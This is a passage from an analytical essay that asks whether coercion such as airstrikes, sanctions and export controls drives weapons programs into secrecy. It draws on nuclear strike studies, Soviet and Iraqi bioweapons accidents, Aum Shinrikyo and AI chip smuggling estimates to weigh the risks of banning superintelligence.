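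In a 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesized that an attack may discourage a state that has barely begun a nuclear program, because rebuilding seems too expensive. Attacking a state that already knows how to make nuclear material would be riskier, because it can rebuild faster and has more people with an interest in doing so. Braut-Hegghammer placed Iran in the second group and warned that bombing could lead its leaders to agree to build a weapon, which they had not yet done. Ramberg argued in 2012 that Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 ended that program because Syria could not rebuild, whereas Iran could.

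In 1981, Iraq had a reactor that had never run and 12 kg of foreign uranium that the IAEA continued to monitor after the bombing. In 2025, Iran had trained engineers, its own centrifuge industry and a large stock of uranium that nobody has inspected since the bombing. The attacks may have damaged Iran's program more than Iraq's and still have left outsiders with a worse problem, because a few hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium is much easier to move than the plants that made it. If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kg of it, they may be unable to tell whether the rest is buried under the ruins or in use somewhere else.

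## Statistics across nuclear programs

Political scientists have compared many nuclear programs, not just single cases such as Iraq and Iran. Some have collected every known attack on nuclear facilities, others have studied sanctions, and one has sorted countries by whether they sought the bomb openly or in secret. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so even the complete lists are short.

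### Many raids on a few programs

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target country's progress towards a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target country was close to a weapon, which is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case for striking.

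In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Any general claim about peacetime strikes before 2025 therefore rests on these two raids. Even if such strikes worked only half the time, there would be a one in four chance that both would succeed.

The wartime attacks are more numerous but hit the same few targets. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes more than a dozen strikes on states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, all against the programs of four countries.

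| Program | Attackers and dates | Result, according to Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (a plant in occupied Norway) | Britain and its allies, 1942 to 1944 | The first raid failed; bombing in 1943 set production back by a few months |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; United States, 1991 and 1993; United States and Britain, 1998 | Minor damage in 1980, a destroyed reactor in 1981, some sites missed in 1991 |
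| Iran | Iraq, from 1984 | Varying damage to an unfinished power plant |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | Heavy damage to a reactor that had not yet started |

Each attack on Iraq after the first hit a program that earlier attacks had already changed, so the five attacks are not independent tests. Iraq bombed the Iranian power plant as part of a wider campaign against industry, so those raids are a poor test of whether bombing delays a weapon. The 2025 strikes on Iran came after the period these studies cover, and they do not add a fifth program to the list because Iran is already on it.

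With so few cases, a disagreement about one of them can change the result. Petrovics (2021, *The Right Tool for the Job*) writes that Iraq and Syria both responded to attack by intensifying their weapons programs, but cites only Braut-Hegghammer's article on Osirak, the Iraqi reactor. Ramberg thinks the Israeli raid ended the Syrian program. Fuhrmann reports that Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about the plant, but hiding the old program is not evidence of a new one. If Ramberg is right, at most one of the two peacetime strikes backfired.

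An attack can set a nuclear program back by years and still drive it underground, so a finding that strikes cause modest delays is not evidence for or against the claim that they make programs more secretive.

### Attackers choose their targets

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines which nuclear programs other states attacked or seriously considered attacking between 1941 and 2000. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to be a target if it was highly autocratic, had fought the potential attacker before, or had very different foreign policy interests from it. They also dispute the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Fuhrmann notes, however, that India decided against bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials feared condemnation.

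Comparing bombed programs with the rest is misleading because attackers choose their targets. An autocratic government with a history of war has more reason than most to want nuclear weapons and to hide its work. If bombed programs are unusually secretive, part of the difference probably existed before the bombing. Kaplow (2015) similarly finds that states whose treaty memberships suggested stronger support for nonproliferation were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities.

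A comparison of Fuhrmann's cases seems to favor bombing, but other differences between the countries may explain the result. Other states seriously considered attacking the programs of Israel, Pakistan, India, South Africa, China and North Korea but decided not to, and all six countries acquired nuclear weapons. None of the four bombed programs is known to have produced one, but defeat in war may have stopped two of them. Germany lost World War II, and Iraq had to admit inspectors after losing the Gulf War. The United States left China and North Korea alone partly because it thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe. A state that is too strong to bomb may also be better able to build a weapon, so its success may have little to do with the absence of an attack.

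In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. They did not rule out an attack, and both countries attacked Iran in 2025. One such event does not refute a statistical tendency, but a handful of past attacks is a weak basis for predicting future ones.

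### Sanctions that work before anyone starts

Sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons program already under way. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this record conceals their main effect, which is to deter states from starting a program. American legislation in the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller finds that sanctions since then have failed to halt existing programs, but that deterrence has helped reduce the rate at which states pursued weapons. The evidence comes from a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

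Miller's explanation is that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear program. Countries that depend on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose, so they don't start one. The governments that go ahead are isolated, so the sanctions that the United States then imposes have little effect on them. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will therefore see mostly failures. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on a later book by Miller. In it, Fuhrmann wrote that the book implies there would otherwise be far more than nine nuclear powers.

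Other things changed during the same decades, including the number of states in the NPT. Researchers can adjust only for changes they can measure, so the size of the deterrent effect is less certain than its direction.

Petrovics studied states that were already seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012 and reached a gloomier conclusion about coercion. The study examines whether a state rolled back its program, even by a small step, and whether it sped the program up. Because a state often faces several policies at once, Petrovics tries to separate the effects of sanctions, military threats, diplomacy and security agreements. Offers of lasting cooperation did most to encourage rollback. Coercion sometimes worked too, but it carried the greatest risk of speeding a program up. Petrovics's explanation is that a threat makes building a bomb riskier but also confirms that the state has an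 enemy it may need to deter.

These findings are compatible with Miller's because Petrovics's sample includes only states that wanted the bomb badly enough to start a program, which excludes the states Miller counts as deterred. Other countries probably saved their harshest measures for the most determined states in the sample. Petrovics accounts for other known influences on proliferation, but no dataset records how determined a government was. The study is therefore better evidence about how to treat an existing program than about whether to threaten penalties in advance.

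Deterrence also depends on sparing those who comply. CNAS, a research center in Washington, argues that the United States has weakened its threats by punishing adversaries, including Iraq, Iran and Libya, even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programs (CNAS 2019). A government that expects sanctions whatever it does has less reason to stop its program.

An open civilian program can make a hidden military one easier to find. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller argues that a country trying to build a bomb is more likely to be caught and to face outside pressure if it also has a nuclear energy program. But Biopreparat's medicines and vaccines provided useful cover for its weapons work, so how well an open program exposes a hidden one seems to depend on the technology and on whether inspectors visit.

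### Why most hiders failed

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), the MIT political scientist Vipin Narang sorted states that pursued nuclear weapons into four groups. Hedgers develop some of the means to build a weapon without deciding to build one. Sprinters build one openly, as fast as they can. Sheltered pursuers rely on a major power to protect them while they work. Hiders put secrecy ahead of speed.

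Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) uses a series of yes-or-no questions to explain whether and how a state seeks nuclear weapons. A state will try to build a bomb only if it faces a serious threat without a formal ally to protect it, and if the people whose support it needs, such as political leaders, officers and scientists, agree on the project. It sprints if nobody could stop it with sanctions or force. Otherwise, it builds under the protection of a major power, or hides the program if it has no such protection.

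Narang's model is the best cross-national support for the claim that coercion makes developers hide. According to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, it correctly predicts more than 85 percent of historical cases. But Narang had to judge whether each country's elites agreed on building a weapon, which is hard to observe in a dictatorship. He also made those judgments knowing what each country had done, so the model might do less well on future cases.

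Miller expects vulnerable states not to start a nuclear weapons program, while Narang expects that vulnerability may only change how a determined state pursues one. Both can be right about different countries. Under the hide-or-quit condition, a large expected penalty deters states that place a modest value on the bomb and leaves those that want it most to work in secret.

By Narang's count, at least 29 countries took steps towards nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded. Six of the 10 sprinted (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India), and three had a protector (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea). Only South Africa built its weapons while hiding its program. It announced in 1993 that it had made them in the 1980s and had since dismantled them.

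Narang also describes Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and Taiwan as hiders at some point, which makes one success among six named cases. If all nine countries that tried and failed had been hiders, the success rate would be one in ten. The rate also depends on how Narang classifies North Korea. IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), a profile of Narang, says that North Korea's secretive development process succeeded, whereas the 2022 book credits Chinese protection. Counting North Korea as a hider would make two successes among seven named cases.

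Narang attributes the failures mainly to secrecy rather than to technical incompetence, the usual explanation. Hiders choose methods that are easy to conceal over faster ones, so their programs take longer and foreign intelligence agencies have more time to find them. He argues that fear of coercion pushed these states into inefficient methods, and regards this as a success for the countries trying to stop them. His comparison covers speed and discovery but not safety, so it does not show whether hidden programs were also more careless.

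The hiders' low success rate probably overstates how much hiding lowers a program's chance of success, because the sprinters were mostly great powers that could have built a bomb in secret more easily than Libya could. Some hiders also came close. Narang says that Syria was within weeks of finishing its secret reactor when Israel destroyed it, although Syria would still have been some way from a bomb.

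Even South Africa's nuclear program did not stay fully hidden, but detection does not stop a program if the governments that find it cannot agree to act. Fuhrmann recounts that in the 1970s the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test there and asked the United States to help attack an important plant. The United States declined, and South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons.

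### Two kinds of missing cases

Lists of nuclear programs leave out states that were deterred before they started, so they make coercion look less effective than it is. They also leave out secret programs that nobody ever found, which makes hiding look less successful than it is. In the invented example below, 20 governments want a forbidden weapon and would all build it openly if nobody threatened them.

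| What each government does under threat | True number | Number historians know about |
|---|---|---|
| Never starts, because of the threat | 12 | 0 |
| Starts in secret, is found and gives up | 2 | 2 |
| Starts in secret, is found and continues | 4 | 4 |
| Starts in secret and is never found | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 6 |

Coercion stopped 14 of the 20 governments, or 70 percent. Historians see a rate of only 33 percent, because they know of six programs and coercion stopped two of them. Two of the eight secret programs, or 25 percent, escaped discovery, but hiding appears never to work because historians know only of the six that were found.

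Correcting only one of these errors can introduce another. A researcher who knows that all 20 governments wanted the weapon, and assumes that those without a known program were deterred, would credit coercion with stopping 16, including the two still working in secret. Miller's sample reduces the first problem by including countries that never started, but programs that nobody detected would still be missing from it.

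For nuclear weapons, the statistics probably omit more deterred states than secret programs. A bomb program needs large plants and many workers, and since the start of the periods Miller and Narang study, several governments have fallen, opened archives or admitted what they did. It would be surprising if many complete programs had left no trace. But small or abandoned efforts could easily have escaped notice, and Narang warns that hiders are getting smarter.

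The recent bombing of Iran will be hard to judge for the same reason. Lawfare suggests that the American strikes may have sent a deterrent signal to other states considering nuclear weapons. If so, their main benefit would be programs that never began, while any program they drove underground might stay unknown for years. The effect of threatening penalties for training certain AI systems would be just as hard to assess, because companies that quietly dropped their plans would leave little evidence.

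### How far a program has advanced

In the 2011 Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer calls it only "a plausible hypothesis" that attacks discourage beginners but may spur on advanced programs, and adds that the outcome also depends on the threats the state faces. An attack could either discourage or spur on states that are partway to making their own nuclear material, because a bomb would then cost more but would also seem more necessary as protection against another attack.

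There is little historical evidence for the hypothesis. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure: the wartime raids in Norway, Osirak, and the Syrian reactor. Kreps and Fuhrmann's finding that early strikes worked best fits the hypothesis, but it is not independent support because they drew it from the same raids. The Syrian case also fits, if Ramberg is right that the program ended.

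Iraq fits the hypothesis badly. Its program was still rudimentary in 1981, so Iraq should have been among the easier states to discourage, yet by Braut-Hegghammer's account the strike had the opposite effect. Iraq could perhaps count as an intermediate case, but the hypothesis is compatible with almost any outcome for those.

Iran could provide a better test, because none of the three earlier targets had an enrichment industry like Iran's in 2025. Braut-Hegghammer thought that bombing could make an Iranian bomb more likely unless someone also addressed Iran's security concerns, but this will be hard to check without inspections.

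## Accidents and technical progress in hidden programs

Biological weapons programs provide better evidence on safety than nuclear ones because escaped germs can kill people outside a laboratory, and investigators can sometimes trace the germs to their source years later. The argument that driving programs underground makes them more dangerous depends on how quickly they progress as well as how safe they are, since a careless project that never makes anything dangerous will mostly harm its own staff.

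### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology center in the city. Any weapons work there would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, showed that the anthrax came from Compound 19. The team visited the city in 1992 and 1993. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, they identified the victims from gravestones, interviews with relatives, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a government list used to compensate families. They counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Soviet physicians had reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, so officials had lied about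 the cause of the outbreak but given a nearly correct death toll.

The team then worked out where 66 of the 77 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and found a pattern that bad meat would not have left. Sixty had been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle died in villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind blew in that direction for most of Monday, April 2, and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Five patients lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended military reserve classes that began next to Compound 19 on April 2.

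The usual explanation for the leak is a missing filter. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers forgot to replace one in an exhaust system and noticed only after spores had escaped. His account is plausible but second-hand, because he worked for Biopreparat and Compound 19 belonged to the military. Smithson also accepts the filter story, but cites American intelligence reports that point to an explosion. In 1980, informants described a loud bang at the site, and in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought pressurized equipment had probably burst. Meselson and colleagues left the cause open.

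No one outside Russia knows how much anthrax escaped. Estimates range from a few milligrams, the low end of the team's calculations, to the Defense Intelligence Agency's 10 kg. Alibek said hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city center, which seems far too many. At a ceramics factory in the path of the spores, 1 to 2 percent of the daytime workers fell ill. Even if everyone in Sverdlovsk had faced that rate, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

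### What the cover-up did to treatment and learning

The military did not tell local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that those authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. The dates that Meselson and colleagues collected support this. The spores escaped on April 2, but doctors did not have laboratory confirmation of anthrax until April 11. By the end of that day, at least 21 of the 66 victims had died.

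Secrecy continued to do harm after the diagnosis, because health workers knew the disease but were wrong about its source. They gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, put up posters about uninspected meat, and burned meat at roadblocks. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so a patient's family was at higher risk only if they had also been downwind. If the health workers had known about the leak, they could have offered antibiotics to everyone who lived or worked in the downwind strip. At least 27 people fell ill after April 11 and died. Antibiotics might not have saved all of them, but many had a week or more between breathing in the spores and becoming sick.

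Some officials may have guessed the truth. In the worst-affected district, fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, and workers paved several dirt streets, which would have been unusual responses to contaminated meat. In mid-April, clinics there began a voluntary vaccination campaign that reached about 80 percent of 59,000 eligible adults. The medical response was still large, but the cover-up delayed and misdirected it.

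Secrecy also kept useful knowledge from doctors elsewhere. Earlier estimates, based on very few cases, put the time between inhaling anthrax and falling ill at two to six days. In Sverdlovsk, some of the people who died did not fall ill until about six weeks after the leak. Doctors need to know how long this delay can be to decide how long to treat people after exposure, but the findings did not appear until 15 years after the leak. Meanwhile, Soviet medical journals blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Soviet physicians presented that explanation in the United States in 1988, and Meselson and three of his later co-authors found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

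Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region when the leak happened in 1979. In May 1992, a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. But the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt, and Smithson notes that Russian diplomats went back to blaming meat. Russia has never published an account of what failed at Compound 19, so managers of other laboratories could not check whether their own had the same fault.

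### Smallpox, Marburg and Iraq's open buildings

In 1971, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Kazakhstan. Ten people fell ill and three died. Smithson, citing a 2002 study by Jonathan Tucker and Zilinskas, attributes the outbreak to an open-air weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island, the Soviet military's test site. Soviet authorities contained the disease but did not report it to the World Health Organization, and the outside world learned of it only about 30 years later. The BWC cannot explain the accident or the secrecy, because the Soviet Union did not sign it until April 1972.

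In May 1988, Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at the Vector institute, pricked himself with a needle while injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. He was wearing thin gloves instead of the thick mitts that staff normally wore to handle animals. Vector had no antiserum to treat him, and he died. The pathologist who performed the autopsy reportedly died too. This account comes from Alibek.

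These accidents happened because people made mistakes, not because Soviet managers ignored safety. The laboratories had much of the equipment that a careful open laboratory would have had. Smithson, who has visited 16 of the program's facilities, describes high-containment suites with airlocks, filtered air, protective suits with their own air supplies, and isolation wards for infected staff. Workers also received vaccines, although these had harsh side effects.

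Iraq took much less care. UN inspectors could hardly believe that Iraqis had produced biological agents and filled weapons in buildings without physical containment. Hussein Kamal told Saddam that staff had been exposed to the agents they were making. Soldiers who moved, guarded and disposed of the weapons may not have known they were biological. The head of the research team, Rihab Taha, did require scientists to practice with safer substitutes before handling dangerous organisms.

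### Accidents in laboratories that nobody hid

Laboratories doing lawful work have also had fatal accidents. The closest comparison is the American weapons program. It was legal, and the public knew it existed from 1946, though most of its work was classified. By the US Army's count, the program's main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had 456 work-related infections between 1943 and 1969, three of them fatal.

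Civilian laboratories had accidents too. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. Her mother also caught it but recovered. After the SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The Beijing infections spread to others, for a total of nine cases there, and one researcher's mother died. In 2004, a scientist at Vector died of Ebola after a needle accident much like Ustinov's. By then, the institute was doing civilian research with foreign partners.

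| Accident | Status of the work | Known deaths | When outsiders learned the likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aralsk, 1971 | Secret, before the BWC | 3 | About 30 years later |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Secret, under the BWC | At least 66 | Suspected within a year, partly admitted after 13 |
| Vector, 1988 | Secret, under the BWC | 1 or 2 | Years later, from a defector |
| Birmingham, 1978 | Open | 1 | Within weeks |
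| SARS laboratories, 2003 and 2004 | Open | 1 | Within weeks |

The hidden accidents in this list killed more people than the others, but nearly all the difference comes from Sverdlovsk. The two groups differ most clearly in how quickly outsiders found out. A public inquiry examined the Birmingham laboratory's failings, though people still dispute how the virus reached Parker. After the Beijing outbreak, the director of China's disease control center resigned. Other laboratories could learn from both accidents while the lessons were still useful.

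The list does not show whether hidden laboratories had accidents more often. A fair comparison would need the number of infections per million hours of work with dangerous organisms, and nobody has that figure for the Soviet or Iraqi programs. Researchers know about 456 infections at Fort Detrick because the Army counted them, while the few known Soviet accidents came to light because the germs reached a town or a witness talked.

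The known deaths are weak evidence of which program was safer. If the Soviet program was ten times as large as the American one and equally safe, three American deaths would correspond to about 30 Soviet deaths over a similar period. The Sverdlovsk accident alone killed more than twice that many, which makes the Soviet program look less safe. Without that one accident, the few other known deaths would make it look much safer than Fort Detrick, which is hard to believe.

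### How much of the carelessness came from secrecy

Military urgency explains some of the danger. In the rush to prepare biological weapons before the Gulf War, Iraqi engineers adapted munitions designed for chemical agents. A legal program with the same deadline might also have neglected safety. But Iraq's main plant, Al Hakam, had begun production in 1989, so the rush cannot account for all of its poor safety.

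Soviet institutions encouraged concealment even where the work was lawful. Smithson describes an economy in which people falsified production records to meet impossible targets. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. No treaty banned the Soviet nuclear program, but the government did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989. The government would probably have lied about Sverdlovsk even if the BWC had not existed.

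The treaty did make it riskier to tell the truth, because an honest account of the Sverdlovsk leak would have invited questions about forbidden weapons. But the Soviet government could have admitted a leak from vaccine research and kept the weapons program hidden. The BWC allows research on protection against disease, and officers at Compound 19 later told the Russian press that they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine in 1979. The government blamed the meat instead, which suggests that habit mattered at least as much as fear of exposure under the treaty.

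The effects of poverty and poor planning are harder to separate from those of secrecy. Smithson writes that Soviet laboratories often lacked the most sophisticated equipment. Vector may have lacked antiserum because supply, planning or communication with other institutes failed. Iraq had to use equipment from civilian factories, so denying supplies may have made the work less safe as well as slower. Its only manufacturing plant with high-level containment was the vaccine factory at Al Daura, which it used for only part of its production.

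Secrecy left Soviet scientists who objected to the work with no independent newspaper, legislator or regulator to tell, and it kept Iraqi soldiers from taking precautions against a danger that nobody had explained. Safety equipment can also attract suspicion. Western visitors to Biopreparat noticed more containment than civilian research required, which helped to undermine the cover story. Managers of a hidden project might therefore skimp on safety to look innocent, although the Soviet managers did install the equipment.

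Fear of exposure could also make a hidden project more careful. If Soviet managers felt that fear, it did not prevent the leak at Compound 19, even though a leak into a large city was one of the surest ways to draw attention to the site. There is good evidence that secrecy made the consequences of accidents worse, but much weaker evidence that it made accidents more frequent.

### Skills that secrecy keeps apart

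The fullest argument that secrecy slows weapons work comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University who interviewed former weapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and the United States. Her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that a program's success depends heavily on how people organize and manage the work, and that hidden programs have more trouble because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. Her 2014 book of the same name adds that the conditions needed to avoid detection conflict with those that help people produce knowledge.

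Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which written instructions capture only in part. People learn it by practice and by working beside someone who already has it. In a large project, some knowledge also belongs to the team as a whole, because each specialist understands only part of the work. Keeping specialists apart may protect the secret, but it also keeps them from noticing one another's errors. Staff who leave take their skills with them, and unused skills fade.

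Secrecy limited the criticism that scientists in the Soviet program could get from others. They were not allowed to discuss their research with people in neighboring laboratories, few could travel abroad, and those doing the most sensitive work could not publish it. But a secret program can still learn from outside science. Soviet agencies collected foreign publications and intelligence, and learned a good deal from documents that the United States had declassified.

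Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), introducing a collection of reviews of the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, list secrecy as only one of several problems in the Soviet program, along with rigid central planning, shortages and political interference. Together, these led staff to concentrate on following the correct procedures and sometimes to fake results. The American program also did badly, although it was legal. It had no unified management, its parts coordinated poorly, and officials kept reorganizing it. According to the book, it cost about $700 million over 27 years and produced a small arsenal with half a dozen agents.

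Both countries also had long delays and repeated failures when they tried to move work from one site or team to another. Legal status did not solve that problem, but the problem matters for a hidden project because its managers may have to move work for reasons unrelated to science.

Iraq's biological program was inefficient too. It produced weapons quickly, but Smithson reports that they would probably have worked badly, and UN inspectors thought Iraq was years away from solving important technical problems. The inspectors were bewildered that one of the three agents it chose was a toxin that can take 40 years to cause liver cancer. Iraqi scientists got funding by proposing their favorite projects to officials who may not have understood them. The program had no outside reviewers, who would probably have objected to the toxin.

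Dictatorship may explain as much of this as secrecy does. Eden and colleagues cite Braut-Hegghammer's later book on the failed nuclear programs of Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists and officials gave their rulers unrealistic reports of progress. Saddam's subordinates had reason to hide bad news from him even on projects that were not secret.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence on what a private group can do in secret. It had roughly 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, owned about two dozen properties there, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) examines how the cult developed biological and chemical weapons, drawing on interviews with members, some of them on death row.

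Aum Shinrikyo's biological program failed completely. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study summarized in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that the cult released large amounts of material in and around Tokyo, apparently without making anyone ill. Its staff were careless and often exposed themselves to the material. One nearly drowned after slipping into a tank. They stayed healthy, almost certainly because the material was harmless.

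Fear of the police slowed the cult. Its members avoided legitimate suppliers because they thought investigators could trace the purchases. In the fall of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for land fraud. The police did not know about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological work until 1992. Eden and colleagues add that the cult lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

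Secrecy was only one reason for Aum's failure. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. Its leaders had short attention spans and underestimated technical problems, and the head of the biological program had no hands-on experience with bacteria. The cult would probably have failed even if it had not feared the police, and a more competent group might do better under the same pressure.

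The case also shows that a project's failure is only limited reassurance, because Aum turned to chemical weapons and in 1995 released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. By then it had been killing its opponents for six years. When neighbors complained of a smell from one of its buildings in 1993, police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. Bleek thinks the lack of consequences emboldened the cult. Earlier and firmer enforcement might have stopped it, so Aum is weak evidence that suppression made a group more dangerous.

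### Huge plants and old strains

The Soviet program had far more money, people and time than Aum, but its most ambitious research had disappointing results. Leitenberg finds that in 1990, after nearly two decades of work on genetically modified weapons, the stockpiles still contained only unmodified strains. Smithson partly disagrees, writing that the military put some modified strains into weapons. Both could be right if the military tested such weapons but did not stockpile them.

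If Leitenberg is right, secrecy probably contributed to the delay, but it was not the only cause. As Zilinskas explains, Soviet biology was far behind when the expansion began. Turning a laboratory result into a reliable product takes years even in an open drug company. The collapse of the Soviet economy then cut off funding before some of the research could lead to anything.

The program built enormous factories despite its secrecy. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants kept ready for wartime, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990, the program had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Western scientists who later visited Biopreparat were appalled by the purpose of the research but impressed by what its staff had achieved with limited equipment.

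The contrast between research and production suggests that secrecy may hinder discovery more than it hinders repeating a known method. Once a team has a method that works, the government can build more plants and train people to follow it. New research depends more on criticism and chance conversations, which are prevented when teams are kept apart. Secrecy might therefore set back a state that only wanted to copy an existing weapon less than one that wanted to invent a new kind.

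### When slowness makes up for carelessness

A slower project can be riskier if the work is dangerous from the first day, as it is with anthrax, because people have more chances to make a fatal mistake. Suppose an open project has a 1 percent chance of a serious leak each year and takes ten years to finish. Its total risk is about 10 percent. A hidden project that was just as careful but took 20 years would have an 18 percent risk, or 33 percent if its yearly risk were also twice as high.

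Slowness helps more when most of the danger comes with success. Suppose an open project has a 60 percent chance of succeeding within ten years, and success brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk over the decade is 6 percent. A hidden project might have only a 20 percent chance of succeeding in the same period. Even if carelessness raised the chance of catastrophe after success to 25 percent, the risk would be 5 percent. This adds time to the earlier break-even calculation. If both projects continued until they succeeded, and nobody used the decade to find the hidden one or prepare for it, the risk would be 25 percent for the hidden project and 10 percent for the open one.

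Superintelligence, as the people who want to ban it describe it, is closer to the second case, because the greatest danger would come from a system that worked. A hidden AI project that was careless but slow could then be less dangerous for some years than a careful one at full speed. How long that lasted would depend partly on how much the slow project could copy from other developers' published methods.

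Aum Shinrikyo's biological program was so incompetent that its carelessness hardly mattered. The Soviet program could make anthrax that killed people kilometers away, so a single mistake at Compound 19 caused the largest documented outbreak of inhaled anthrax. Secrecy may have delayed the program's new strains by years, but that did not protect the people of Sverdlovsk, because the old strains were already deadly enough to cause the outbreak.

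## How AI developers have acted under export controls and in the open

The US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China is the nearest thing to coercion that any AI developer has experienced. None has yet faced an international ban or an air raid. The Commerce Department imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it added a license requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

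The controls are an imperfect stand-in for a ban on superintelligence, because their purpose was to keep the United States ahead. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. Chinese law also does not enforce the controls, and even reselling the smuggled chips is legal in China. Chinese developers can announce their models and publish their methods, so their projects are open under the definitions used here, though some developers may need to hide their hardware.

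### How many chips reached China

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled AI chips into China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the figure for 2024 at around 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers repeatedly simulated small and large smuggling operations, basing their number and size on news reports where possible. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, but the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

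One study's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about 10 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024. Its estimates range from 1 to 40 percent, so the smuggling could have been minor or a serious failure of export controls.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, gives a newer estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. Its median estimate for chips smuggled through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the upper end more than half.

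Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, and gave 700,000.

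The two probably include some of the same chips, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The detection rate is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI allows for a rate anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Super Micro, an American server maker whose staff prosecutors have accused of smuggling, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. If either case turned out to be much smaller than journalists and prosecutors believe, the estimate would fall substantially.

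Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on indictments or newspapers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, and this comparison covers only one country, but the gap makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

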